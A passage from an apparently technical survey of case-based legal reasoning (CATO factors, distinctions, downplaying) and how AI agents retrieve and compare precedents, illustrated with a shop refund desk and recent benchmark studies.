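Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he and his doctoral student Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to argue from cases. They replaced HYPO's dimensions with factors, which are either present in a case or absent. CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side, and a case base of 148 cases. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists all the factors. Factors favoring the plaintiff include bribing an employee (F2) and security measures (F6). Those favoring the defendant include disclosing secrets to outsiders (F10) and information that others could work out by taking the product apart, or reverse engineering it (F16).

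The absence of a factor generally favours neither side. Security measures are the exception, and CATO handles them with two factors. F6 favours a plaintiff who took such measures, and F19 favours the defendant when the plaintiff took none. Neither factor applies if the plaintiff took some precautions but too few to count in its favour.

With factors, a few set operations find all the distinctions. In the result model's notation, with $w$ for the precedent's winner and $l$ for its loser, the distinctions between precedent $P$ and target $X$ are

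$$D = (P^{w} \setminus X^{w}) \cup (X^{l} \setminus P^{l})$$

where $\setminus$ means "without" and $\cup$ joins the two sets. A distinction is thus either a strength that the winner had in the precedent and the same side now lacks, or a new strength for the side that lost. The formula gives {heavy use} for request A and {prompt report} for request B. The result model binds exactly when $D$ is empty, so CATO's distinctions are all the ways in which a precedent can fail to control a case under that model.

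Two kinds of difference remain, and neither belongs in $D$. The target may contain a new strength for the side that won the precedent, or it may lack a strength that the losing side had in the precedent. Both strengthen the argument for following the precedent, so a lawyer who cites either one as a distinction helps the opponent.

### The bartender and the software company

Tony Mason, a bartender, invented Lynchburg Lemonade, a cocktail of Jack Daniel's whiskey, triple sec, sweet and sour mix and 7-Up. He discussed the recipe with a sales representative of the distillery. About a year later the distillery was preparing a national promotion for the drink, and Mason received nothing. He sued, and the jury found for him but awarded one dollar.

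Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013), in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, treat *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* as an undecided case and let Mason's side cite *M. Bryce and Associates v. Gladstone*. Bryce, a software company, had shown a prospective customer its method for building information systems, in the hope of a sale. The customer then produced a manual that duplicated the method's procedures and forms. Bryce won. The factor lists are:

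| Factor | Side it favours | *Mason* (target) | *Bryce* (plaintiff won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| F4 Defendant agreed not to disclose it | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| F6 Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| F15 Plaintiff's product was unique | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| F16 Others could reverse-engineer it | Defendant | Yes | No |
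| F18 The two products were identical | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| F21 Defendant knew it was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |

The cases share F1, F6 and F21. *Bryce* therefore supports the view Mason needs, that security measures and the defendant's knowledge outweigh a disclosure in negotiations.

Four factors differ between the cases. F15 is a difference but not a distinction, because a unique product helps Mason, and Bryce won without one. The other three are distinctions the distillery can argue. Bryce had a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and a rival whose product was identical (F18), and according to this list Mason had neither. Mason's recipe could also be reverse-engineered (F16), which could not be argued against Bryce.

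### How to downplay a distinction

*Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* (Aleven and Ashley, 1997) describes the eight kinds of argument move that CATO can generate. Most have a counterpart in HYPO, but two were new. One side can *emphasise* a distinction, and the other can *downplay* it by arguing that it doesn't matter legally.

Both moves rely on a *factor hierarchy*. The 26 factors are at the bottom. Abstract factors above them stand for broader legal concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. The issues the court has to decide are at the top. Each link means that the lower item is a reason for or against the higher one. For example, security measures are a reason to conclude that the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and a disclosure in negotiations is a reason to doubt it. A factor can have more than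 one parent.

Prakken and colleagues reduce downplaying to two relations between factors. Two factors with a common ancestor can *substitute* for each other if they favour the same side, and *cancel* each other if they favour opposite sides. A distinction that cannot be downplayed in either way is a *significant distinction*, and the opponent can emphasise it.

Mason's side can cancel F16 (reverse engineering) with F15 (unique product), because both factors bear on whether the information was available to others. A patient competitor might have worked out the recipe from the drink, but only Mason's bar served it, which suggests that nobody had.

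Bryce had a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and Mason did not, but Mason had taken security measures (F6). Both count as efforts to keep the secret, so F6 can stand in for F4. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Bryce had taken security measures as well as having the agreement. The same is true if Mason's side relies on F21, the distillery's knowledge that the recipe was confidential, which shares another parent with F4. The formal definition requires only that something in the target case address the same concern. The distillery's lawyer would certainly argue that the concern is met less fully than before.

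**F18 (identical products)** is evidence that the defendant used the secret. None of Mason's listed factors shares an ancestor with it in Prakken and colleagues' version of the hierarchy, so none can substitute for it. This distinction is significant, and in their formal system it defeats the argument from *Bryce*.

That result seems odd, since the distillery was promoting Mason's own drink under the name he gave it. Prakken and colleagues suggest that the products may have been too obviously identical for anyone to list the fact. *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) does include F18 in its factor list for *Mason*, because the distillery marketed exactly the same kind of cocktail. If we add F18 to the table, it becomes a shared factor and is no longer a distinction. Mason's side can downplay the two distinctions that remain, and the argument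 from *Bryce* now succeeds. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the person who read the case recorded this one factor.

### Which downplaying arguments are any good

Two factors can easily share an ancestor when the hierarchy has only a few issues at the top. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a made-up dispute in which the defendant bribed an employee. The plaintiff cites a precedent won by the victim of a deception, and the defendant objects that there was no deception this time. One reply is that bribery substitutes for deception, since both are improper ways to get information. Another reply, equally valid under some formal definitions, is that the deception in the precedent was cancelled out because the information was available elsewhere. The second reply makes little sense, because whether somebody lied to get the information is a separate question from whether it was available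 elsewhere.

The original CATO was more careful. Bench-Capon explains that a downplaying argument in CATO is more persuasive when the common ancestor is closer. According to *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997), its algorithms also block an interpretation of a difference if other factors strongly contradict it, and they determine how abstractly to describe the difference. Bench-Capon proposes comparing the cases one issue at a time. Nobody in the made-up dispute denies that bribery is improper, so it doesn't matter that an earlier defendant used a different improper method, and the objection never arises.

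The return desk could have a small hierarchy of its own. In request B, a dated photograph of the fault from the day of delivery would help show who caused the damage, as a prompt report would, so the customer's side could substitute the photograph for the report. In request A, an instruction from the shop's support line to keep using the goods could cancel the heavy use, because it bears on whether the shop may hold that use against the customer. The prompt report doesn't bear on that question, so an agent that wrote "the goods are worn, but the customer reported the fault at once" would have mentioned the distinction without answering it.

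### What law students learned from CATO

Aleven and Ashley tested CATO for three weeks in a legal writing course for first-year students at the University of Pittsburgh School of Law. One group used the program, while a control group studied the same skills in small classes with a highly experienced instructor. The CATO group improved significantly in basic argument skills, by about as much as the control group, but did worse than the control group at writing a legal memo, a longer task that combines those skills.

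Aleven and Ashley also had CATO's answers graded blind alongside the students'. The program was among the best in the class on the test of argument skills but below average on the memo, the same pattern as the students it taught. In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, Aleven attributes the students' difficulty to practising each component separately, and recommends teaching with the full complexity present from the start. Someone can evidently learn to pick out and answer distinctions as a separate skill and may still be unable to put together a whole decision.

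Desai and Ashley report that law students often find facts that differ without realising that only some of them are distinctions, and may cite differences that hurt their own side. Their revised program, CATO-Dial, puts the student in a simulated courtroom. In one exercise, the student defends the distillery against Mason, and the opposing lawyer cites *Boeing v. Sierracin*, which the plaintiff won. A student might answer that *Boeing* is different because Mason's product was unique and the distillery's was identical. The opposing lawyer thanks the student for the concession, because those facts make Mason's claim stronger than Boeing's was. If Boeing won, Mason should win more easily. The student's useful distinctions are the reverse engineering, which is present in *Mason* but not in *Boeing*, and three strengths that Boeing had and Mason did not: a nondisclosure agreement, restrictions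 on what outsiders could do with the secrets, and the defendant's use of restricted materials.

(The restrictions on outsiders are an interesting case. They helped Boeing because Boeing had disclosed secrets to outsiders in the first place. The factor list for *Mason* contains no such disclosure, so Mason's side could fairly reply that there was nothing to restrict.)

Forty-five undergraduates who had places at law schools began the experiment. Half used CATO-Dial, and the rest used the original program, which gave the same information as an explanation instead of a dialogue. The two groups did about equally well on questions like those they had practised. When they had to apply the skill to copyright law, which was new to them, the CATO-Dial group averaged 6.4 out of 10 and the other group averaged 2.0. The grader also more often credited the CATO-Dial students with avoiding the opponent's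 argument and with knowing which side a fact favoured.

Only 22 students produced usable results, 15 from the CATO-Dial group and 7 from the other. The rest dropped out or did too little of the relevant work. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the students who stayed may have differed from those who left. The result is at most weak evidence that people learn which differences matter by having someone exploit their mistakes.

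### Who assigns the factors

HYPO and CATO start from factors that someone has already identified in each judgment, which is the hardest part of the reading. That person has to decide whether security measures were sufficient or products were identical, and the disagreement over F18 in *Mason* shows what can depend on such decisions. The lists for *Boeing* differ even more. Desai and Ashley list a nondisclosure agreement, security measures and restricted materials as factors for the plaintiff. Bench-Capon's list has none of these but includes a unique product, which they leave out. Bench-Capon warns that these codings are for illustration, so the mismatch is weak evidence about how often careful coders disagree, but it does show that a list of factors is one person's reading of a case.

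Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus later built SMILE, a program that automatically finds the factors in a case's text. It performed noticeably worse than the programs that reasoned from hand-coded factors. Researchers have since tried language models on CATO's scheme. An agent has the same problem of identifying factors whenever a record enters the case base, as with the unrecorded condition of the first customer's goods.

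### Matters of degree

CATO's factors are simpler than HYPO's dimensions because the person who codes the case has already decided which side each fact favours. Disclosing a secret to one supplier and disclosing it to a thousand customers may both be coded as F10, and the factors then give a lawyer no basis for arguing that a thousand is different. Two requests at the return desk could likewise both have the factor "heavy use" when one pair of shoes was worn for a month of commuting and the other for a marathon season.

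Factors remain popular because they make cases easy to compare, and researchers have tried to add degrees while keeping factors. They have also brought CATO's hierarchy into the formal theory of precedent. Van Woerkom and colleagues (2023) generalised Horty's theory so that a past case can constrain a court at an intermediate step, such as whether the plaintiff kept its secret, as well as on the final outcome. Bench-Capon criticised hierarchical models of this kind. Prakken (2025) replies that some of the examples behind the criticism seem to treat an intermediate factor as a dimension, with degrees, and that a version of the model built on dimensions can handle them. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a concern such as secrecy is a yes-or-no question or a matter of degree.

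### From arguments to predictions

HYPO and CATO produce arguments but don't decide cases. In the abstract of his dissertation, Ashley describes law as a field with "no right answers", only arguments between competing interpretations of cases and facts. That suits a teaching program, but a customer at a return desk needs an answer. After CATO has listed the distinctions and the replies, someone must still judge whether the replies are good enough. Precedents alone will seldom settle this, because CATO's factors allow about 67 million pairings of opposing reasons and the program had 148 cases to rank them with.

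Ashley (2002), in *An AI model of case-based legal argument from a jurisprudential viewpoint*, discusses two related problems that legal theorists have raised about analogy: how to weigh competing principles and what to do about precedents that were wrong. The second is acute for an agent with uneven records, because the procedures above take each recorded outcome as given. A refund paid by mistake therefore supports the next customer's argument as much as a carefully considered one does.

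Issue-based prediction (IBP), by Brüninghaus and Ashley, adapts CATO to predict who will win. Under its fixed rules, the plaintiff wins only if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it, and each of these issues breaks down into smaller questions. IBP uses factors and past cases to decide each smaller question separately, then applies the rules. On 184 cases, it predicted 91.8% of the outcomes correctly and abstained on only one. A version of CATO predicted 77% correctly, with 22 abstentions, and a version of HYPO 67.9%, with 50. The comparison is harsh on the older programs, which weren't designed for prediction. When HYPO gave an answer, it was right 93.3% of the time, so most of its shortfall came from abstaining. A program that abstains when the precedents conflict may be the better model for a desk that can pass hard cases to a person.

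Other successors try to explain why one factor should outweigh another. In *The role of context in case-based legal reasoning*, Hafner and Berman (2002) argue that a good model must consider the purposes behind the law as well as the facts and legal issues. In value-based programs, each factor promotes some value, such as keeping confidences or rewarding independent work, and past decisions show which values the courts put first. The program can then suggest an answer for a pair of factors that no precedent has compared. At the return desk, the fault would stand for the customer's interest in getting what she paid for, and heavy use for the shop's interest in not refunding her for use she has already had. If past decisions consistently put the customer's interest first, that would favour a refund in request A even though none of them involved worn goods. But someone has to choose the values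 and assign the factors to them, and a customer who disagreed with the result could reasonably dispute either step.

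## Retrieving past cases: similarity and applicability

HYPO had few enough cases to check every one against the target. An agent with thousands of records has to pick a few, usually by embedding similarity, before comparing them closely with the target. This search can rank a case first even though it doesn't apply to the target, or miss a case that would have changed the decision.

### Why one decisive word hardly changes the score

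A single word in a long description has little effect on the embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence saying that extra money "may be available" for a grant programme. A second version, in which the money "may very well be available", has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the first. Negating one of the two raises the similarity to 0.98, even though the sentences now contradict each other.

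This happens because models learn what a word means from the words around it, and a statement and its denial share nearly all their words, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail even a simple test with one sentence and its negation. Further training on contrasting examples helps a good deal with negation, but "heavily used" is not a negation. The phrase matters at the return desk because of the shop's policy, which was not part of the embedding model's training. If a customer writes 300 words about a coffee machine with a faulty switch and mentions once that she has run it all day for a year, her message will match earlier messages about faulty switches, whatever condition those machines were in.

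The opposite failure occurs when the decisive record shares no words with the request. *Jetriever* (2026) describes an agent that could recall a user's nut allergy when asked about it, but didn't use it when suggesting a recipe. The paper cites InMind, a benchmark of 125 such tasks. When the testers put the needed memory into the prompt, GPT-5-mini applied it correctly in 84.0% of tasks. When six memory systems had to find it, the best managed 14.4%, and plain embedding search managed at most 16.0%. So the model could usually apply the memory once it was in the prompt, and most of the failures came from the search. At the return desk, the only record that deals with wear may be the shop's refusal to take back a heavily used kettle, which has hardly a word in common with a request about worn hiking boots.

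### Choosing what the search compares

Searching the **whole text** of past cases needs no preparation and keeps details that nobody thought to label. It suits highly repetitive work. *MemRL* (2026) compares the similarity of tasks within each benchmark with how much the system's memory helps. ALFWorld's household tasks were the most similar and gained 17 percentage points, while more varied programming and operating-system tasks gained 10 or 11. The comparison covers only a few benchmarks, and MemRL also learns which records are useful, so the results are stronger evidence for using memory in repetitive work than for plain similarity search.

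Searching by **goal** can find useful experience in a task that looks different overall. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing past experience for an agent doing 300 household tasks in a simulator. The agent completed 50.0% of tasks without any past experience. With the same similarity search each time, it completed 54.0% using whole past runs, 54.7% using single actions and 58.3% using subgoals such as picking up a hammer. But request A and its precedent have the same goal, a refund for faulty goods, so an index of goals would match them perfectly and leave out the wear.

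Legal search engines can also index the disputed issue and the reasoning. In an example from *ReaKase-8B* (2025), the issue in a Canadian immigration case was whether coercion amounted to duress. A search that used the reasoning returned a case that applied the same test for duress but reached the opposite result. A search without it returned a case that cited the same section of the statute but concerned procedural fairness. The example was chosen to illustrate the paper's method, but a decision-maker does need cases with opposite results to see the limits of the test.

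**Structured tags** name a few attributes of each record, such as the operation and the object. They keep a decisive word from being overlooked in a long text, but only if the tagging scheme includes that attribute. If a return desk tagged only the product and the type of request, its tags would still omit the product's wear.

If cases are indexed by **factors**, the program can return a precedent together with its distinctions by subtracting sets of factors, as CATO does. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) works through an example in which the target's only distinction is that the defendant knew the information was confidential. As with CATO, the result depends on how accurately each record is coded.

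For most return desks, it makes sense to find candidate cases with a text search and then compare them using a short list of factors taken from the policy.

### A score with four parts

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STRATA*, combine several of these indexes. STRATA is a memory for agents that stores procedures from past tasks. Each record has a description of what the procedure does, a statement of its goal and when it applies, and tags for the application, operation and object. The score for a query $q$ and a record $n$ is

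$$s(q,n) = 0.40\,c + 0.25\,g + 0.30\,t + 0.05\,w$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity between the query and the description, and $g$ is the cosine similarity between the query and the goal statement. The tag score $t$ is the number of tags the query and the record share, divided by the number of distinct tags across both. The term $w$ measures how many words they have in common.

Suppose the task is to cool tin until it solidifies, and the memory holds one procedure for heating tin and another for cooling lead. With invented but plausible inputs, the scores are:

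| Part | Weight | "Heat tin" | "Cool lead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Goal | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Tags | 0.30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shared words | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | **0.71** | **0.665** |

The wrong procedure, "heat tin", ranks first. The tags don't help because the query's tags are {cool, tin}, and each record shares one of them. Sharing the metal counts as much as sharing the operation, even though the agent must not heat the tin. If the tag score counted only the operation, "heat tin" would drop to 0.61 and "cool lead" would rise to 0.865. But somebody would first have to decide that the operation matters more than the metal, and in another task the reverse could be true.

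Tags did help a great deal in the experiments. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the stronger of two language models, the full score averaged 75.3 across the benchmarks. Removing the tags lowered this to 60.9, and searching by description alone gave 59.3. Tags evidently separate many records that a text search confuses. They fail in the tin example because neither record matches on both counts, whereas a stored procedure for cooling tin would have scored higher than either.

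STRATA also has a cut-off. If no record scores at least 0.35, the agent gets no memory, on the view that having none is better than having a misleading one. Both records in the example clear this easily. Raising the cut-off wouldn't help, because any value that excluded "heat tin" would also exclude "cool lead", which scores lower.

### Links between opposite procedures

STRATA links records whose operations are opposites. When the search retrieves one of them, the program adds the other, with a warning not to confuse the two. The objects don't have to match, so retrieving the procedure for heating tin also adds the one for cooling lead. The model still has to work out which procedure the task requires.

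The links are meant to prevent *negative transfer*, in which an agent performs worse with retrieved experience than without it. Zhu and colleagues' most striking example comes from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments where a serious mistake can make the score negative. An agent without memory succeeded on a family of tasks about finding living things, but Hermes, an open-source agent with a flat memory, scored -100 with one language model and -80 with the other. Hermes had retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it step by step.

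Flat storage alone doesn't explain this result, because a plain list of past episodes, which Zhu and colleagues also tested, scored slightly above the agent without memory on ScienceWorld. Hermes probably had other problems, because it also did much worse than the agent without memory on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps where the warning links made little difference.

Switching the links off within STRATA is a better test of them. Its ScienceWorld score was 78.7 without links, 89.8 with links placed by hand and 96.7 with links placed by a rule. But ScienceWorld had only 23 tasks, and the final memory contained only four procedures. Two tasks going from -100 to 100 would raise the average by 17.4 points, almost the whole 18-point gain. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that STRATA beats its rivals on ScienceWorld, because the scores vary too much between runs. The evidence from ALFWorld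 is firmer because it had 134 tasks, and the links raised the score there from 89.5 to 98.6. On WebArena, which tests web browsing and has few opposite operations, they added only 1.8 points.

The rule recognizes opposites only from a fixed list that the researchers wrote, which contains two pairs, heat/cool and create/delete. Neither pair obviously covers finding living things, so the rule might not have caught the mistake that lost Hermes 100 points. A return desk would need its own list, perhaps with "nearly new" and "heavily used", and the list would help only with differences that someone had foreseen. The model also has to act on the warning. In three tasks designed as traps, STRATA delivered the warning and the right procedure every time, but success still depended on how the model used them.

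### Choosing from a list of candidates

Another approach is to retrieve several candidates and let a language model choose among them. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests this step with Korean court decisions. The model receives the facts of a case and a selection of precedents, and answers yes or no to whether the selection is correct. The correct precedents are those the court cited, and the wrong ones are unrelated cases.

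Across 13 models, this was the hardest of four legal tasks, with a mean F1 score of 0.534. F1 combines the share of right items a model finds with the share of its picks that are right. The benchmark averages it over the yes and no answers, and a perfect score is 1. The models did worst on items designed to catch omissions, with a mean of 0.293. They got 33% of those items right, while always giving the more common answer would have got 76% right. The best model, gpt-5.4, answered every version correctly for 78.2% of the precedent items.

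The averages make the task look harder than it is for a good model. At least seven of the 13 models were small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and two answered yes to nearly everything, including incomplete lists. But the wrong candidates were unrelated cases, which are much easier to reject than the ones an agent will often face, such as a procedure for heating tin when the task is to cool it. For a return desk, the omission result matters most, because an agent that is given the original refund case but not the kettle refusal may well treat the list as complete.

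### Cases that look alike and cases that can be adapted

Researchers in case-based reasoning questioned similarity search in the 1990s. Barry Smyth and Mark Keane built Déjà Vu, a program that writes control software for vehicles in a steel mill by adapting software from past cases. They argued that the best case to retrieve is the easiest to adapt, which may not be the one that looks most like the new problem.

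Smyth and Keane's *Retrieving Reusable Design Cases* gives an example in which the target is to move a buggy forward to a certain machine at two speeds, first fast and then slow. One past case moves the same buggy forward to the same machine at a single speed. Another raises a lifting platform at two speeds. The buggy case differs from the target only in speed, but the platform case is easier to adapt, because the program can swap the vehicle, direction and destination by changing a few settings, while adding a second speed requires new commands.

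Déjà Vu therefore consults its adaptation rules during the search, a method called *adaptation-guided retrieval*. It matches a feature of an old case to a feature of the new problem only if it has a rule for converting one into the other, and it drops any case that leaves part of the new problem uncovered. It then ranks the remaining cases by the estimated work of adapting them, including work caused by side effects. For example, making a vehicle faster may cause it to run out of power.

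In *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, Smyth and Keane compared Déjà Vu's retrieval method with a standard similarity search on 45 target problems. With 45 stored cases from one factory layout, the similarity search found the most adaptable case 70% of the time. With 120 cases from eight layouts, it did so only 12% of the time, because it favoured cases that matched the layout exactly but were harder to adapt. Déjà Vu's method found the most adaptable case every time in both trials, which is unsurprising if the program's own rules also determined which case counted as most adaptable. The similarity search's drop from 70% to 12% is more informative, since it shows how irrelevant matches can outweigh relevant ones as a case base grows. Smyth and Keane accept that better weights would improve the similarity search, but point out that choosing them would require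 the same knowledge of adaptation that Déjà Vu uses.

The same argument applies to decisions if we replace the difficulty of adapting a case with the material difference between cases. A refund on a faulty toaster supports a refund on a faulty coffee machine without further argument, but a refund on nearly new goods supports one on worn goods only if someone can explain why the wear doesn't matter. A good search for the return desk would therefore ignore the difference in product and give heavy weight to the difference in condition, which it can do only with information from the policy.

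Later work keeps similarity as a starting point. *Approaching Adaptation Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Reasoning* (2019) starts with the nearest cases because an adaptable case may be too unlike the target. When the nearest cases are not likely to be adaptable, it adds others that are. *UpliftMem* (2026) describes a similar shift in agent memory, from retrieving records that are close in meaning to retrieving records that improve the agent's results. This works where the agent can tell whether it succeeded, which an agent at a return desk cannot do if nobody reviews the refunds.

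### When to retrieve nothing

A similarity search without a cut-off always returns the nearest record, however poor the match. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, tested how well different policies choose a record when a suitable one exists and choose none otherwise. They used 752 queries from web tasks, and the memory contained experience from a task of the same type for 363 of them but not for the other 389. The last column below combines the two results, weighted by the number of queries.

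| Policy | Chose a matching record | Correctly chose nothing | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest record, no cut-off | 59.8% | 0% | 29% |
| Nearest record, cut-off 0.65 | 33.3% | 72.2% | 53% |
| Nearest record, cut-off 0.75 | 7.4% | 99.5% | 55% |
| Nearest five, then a model chooses | 75.2% | 62.0% | 68% |

An agent that never retrieved anything would have been right for 52% of these queries, so the cut-offs added little. The scores of useful and useless records overlap too much for one number to separate them. A model choosing from the five nearest records did much better, although it still picked one in 38% of the queries where nothing matched. It did worse when choosing from the entire memory, finding a match in only 47.8% of the queries that had one. A match here means the same type of task, so a matching record may still not be applicable. Song and colleagues didn't test whether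 the better choices improved the agent's work at equal cost.

Gu and colleagues make the test of applicability explicit. Each record states the conditions for using it, and the agent uses the record only if the facts it has established satisfy them all and the goal isn't already achieved. If no record qualifies, the agent acts without one. Adding this check to the similarity search raised success on the 300 household tasks from 58.3% to 64.3%. The rule also handles missing information sensibly, because a condition that nobody has confirmed doesn't count as met. At the return desk, the agent would have to ask about the state of the goods before relying on a precedent that requires them to be nearly new. (A procedure can still fail after passing the check, if conditions change while the agent is carrying it out.)

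*PATH-Bench* (2026) adds a step that judges each retrieved item against the current task and passes it on in full, reduces it to general guidance, or leaves it out. In tests with three agents and two datasets, the step reduced the loss of earlier abilities in every condition and improved performance on new tasks in most settings.

Strict filtering suits procedures better than decisions. An agent that sees the steps for heating tin may simply carry them out, so hiding them is safer. But if the return desk's search hid the original refund from the agent handling request A because of the wear, the precedent would in effect be distinguished before anyone had considered whether it should be, and there would be no record of it. The agent should see both the original refund, with the difference marked, and the kettle refusal.

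The strongest reason to retrieve nothing is that the agent already has what it needs. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that more memory may fill a particular gap, but may also repeat what is already in the prompt or add distracting detail. If the policy guarantees a refund for any faulty item returned within the deadline, a customer who meets those terms should get one, and an old case can only confuse the agent. If the policy leaves the request open and no past case is relevant, the agent should decide from the policy or pass the request to a person, and record that it found no precedent.

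## Whether language models can pick out the differences that matter

Once a precedent is in the prompt, the language model has to compare it with the target case. CATO did this with set operations and a handwritten hierarchy. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, released in October 2025 and presented at a conference in March 2026, Li Zhang, Matthias Grabmair, Morgan Gray and Kevin Ashley tested whether language models can follow the same procedure. Every model they tested listed the distinctions perfectly, but none found the exact set of significant ones in much more than a third of the cases.

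### Three tasks built on CATO

A program generated the cases by sampling from CATO's 26 factors, with four factors in the target case and four in the precedent. Each task had 253 such pairs. A second program, the solver, worked out the correct answers from formal rules. The tasks were:

- **Task 1:** list all the distinctions between the two cases.
- **Task 2:** take one distinction and judge whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether the other side could downplay it.
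- **Task 3:** list all the significant distinctions, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasise and the other side cannot downplay.

For Tasks 2 and 3, the models also received the factor hierarchy as the text of a diagram, with links marked strong or weak. A factor with only a weak link to a legal concern gives that concern no support if the same case has an opposing factor with a strong link to it. A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it supports a concern for which the same side has no support in the other case. The opponent can downplay the distinction if that side does have support in the other case for any concern the distinction relates to.

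In the paper's worked example, the only distinction between the two cases is that the new defendant knew the information was confidential. The company that lost the earlier case had no evidence that its former employee had notice of confidentiality. The new plaintiff can therefore emphasise the difference, and the defendant has no way to downplay it.

All six models scored 100% on Task 1. The five that reason at length before answering scored between 64.82% and 92.09% on Task 2, and between 11.46% and 33.99% on Task 3. The sixth, a version of Qwen3 without that reasoning step, scored 30.04% on Task 2 and 0% on Task 3.

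The written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b shows how it reached one wrong answer. The model correctly found four distinctions between the target case and a precedent the defendant had won. One was that the products in the target case were identical (F18), which favours the plaintiff. The model called this distinction significant because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the plaintiff on the same issues. But the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information (F22). In the hierarchy, this factor leads through the concern "questionable means" to one of the issues that F18 supports. The model missed that path, so it missed how the defendant could reply.

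The answer was wrong under the study's rules, but a lawyer might partly agree with it. Identical products suggest that the defendant used the secret, while invasive techniques concern how the defendant got it. Bench-Capon's objection to loose downplaying applies here, because the two factors are connected only at a high level of the hierarchy. The solver checks whether a model followed the rules, but the rules only approximate which differences matter in law.

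### How much of the drop comes from the scoring

Task 3 gives credit only for the exact set. A model that judges three distinctions correctly and one incorrectly scores the same as a model that gets all four wrong. If a model judges each distinction correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all $n$ right is

$$P(\text{exact set}) = p^{\,n}$$

If a pair has four distinctions, a model that judges each with 90% accuracy would get all four right 66% of the time, and a model with 70% accuracy would do so 24% of the time. A model can therefore score low on Task 3 even if it judges individual distinctions fairly well. The last column below applies the formula to each model's Task 2 score, assuming four distinctions per pair.

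| Model | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 3 predicted from Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 92.09% | 23.32% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 21.74% | 54% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 78.66% | 33.99% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08% | 22.53% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 11.46% | 18% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30.04% | 0.00% | 1% |

The scoring accounts for nearly all of the drop for Qwen3 with reasoning, but far less of it for gpt-5. With four factors on each side, a pair can have at most eight distinctions, and even if every pair had eight, the formula would predict 52% for gpt-5. The prediction would be higher still if gpt-5's errors tended to fall in the same pairs. A score of 23% on sets of four would mean that gpt-5 judged each distinction correctly only about 69% of the time.

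So gpt-5 probably got worse when it had to judge several distinctions in one answer. The Task 3 pairs may instead have been harder, since the researchers tailored the pairs to each task. Running both tasks on the same pairs would settle this. Until then, asking about one difference at a time seems sensible for an agent.

The exact-set score also doesn't separate omitted distinctions from added ones. A model that leaves out a significant distinction may follow a precedent it should have distinguished, while one that adds an insignificant distinction may depart from a precedent without good reason. The gpt-oss-120b trace shows the second error, but one trace isn't enough to tell which is more common. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, complain that researchers in legal language processing focus too much on convenient but uninformative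 metrics, and that criticism partly applies to this score.

### Whether longer reasoning hurts

The study's title refers to the finding that models wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones. On Task 2, gpt-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (words or pieces of words) when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. The paper calls the pattern consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used almost the same number of tokens either way on Task 2, and about 7% more when it was right on Task 3.

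The obvious explanation is that harder pairs lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, just as people spend longer on difficult sums and get more of them wrong. The correlation therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors. Testing that would require varying the length of reasoning on the same pairs.

The study's closest thing to such a test is its comparison of the two versions of Qwen3, which strongly favours reasoning. The version that reasons first scored 79% on Task 2, against 30% for the other, and only that version got any Task 3 pairs right. Qwen's developers trained the versions separately, so the reasoning step may not account for the whole gap. Qwen3 with reasoning also wrote more than any other model on Task 3 and got the best score. It restated the definitions repeatedly but worked through the concerns one by one, whereas gpt-oss-120b's much shorter trace omitted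 the path that mattered.

### What the models didn't have to do

The models in this study received symbols such as F18(p) instead of stories, together with the definitions and an example. The letter in parentheses marks the side that the factor favours. Task 1 therefore requires only subtracting one short list from another, which takes a line of code. A perfect score on it is no evidence that a model would pick out the words "heavily used" in a long message about a faulty switch.

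The low scores on Task 3 may not carry over to ordinary cases either. A model might misread an abstract diagram and still understand that a customer who kept using a kettle because the shop told them to can answer the complaint about wear. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that familiar narratives would hide a model's weakness at this kind of reasoning, because the model can adapt solutions from its training data. The study doesn't test either suggestion.

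The models are also old. The newest are from August 2025, and there don't appear to be published results for later models on these tasks, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. The division into three tasks is still useful because it separates finding a difference from judging its importance.

### Comparing cases written in prose

In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) used past cases written in prose. They chose ten factors that bear on a credit card application, such as a limited credit history or a stable job. They had a language model turn combinations of these factors into short stories about applicants and told it not to reuse the factors' wording. One story describes a history of missed or late payments as "a few instances of overdue bills from years past".

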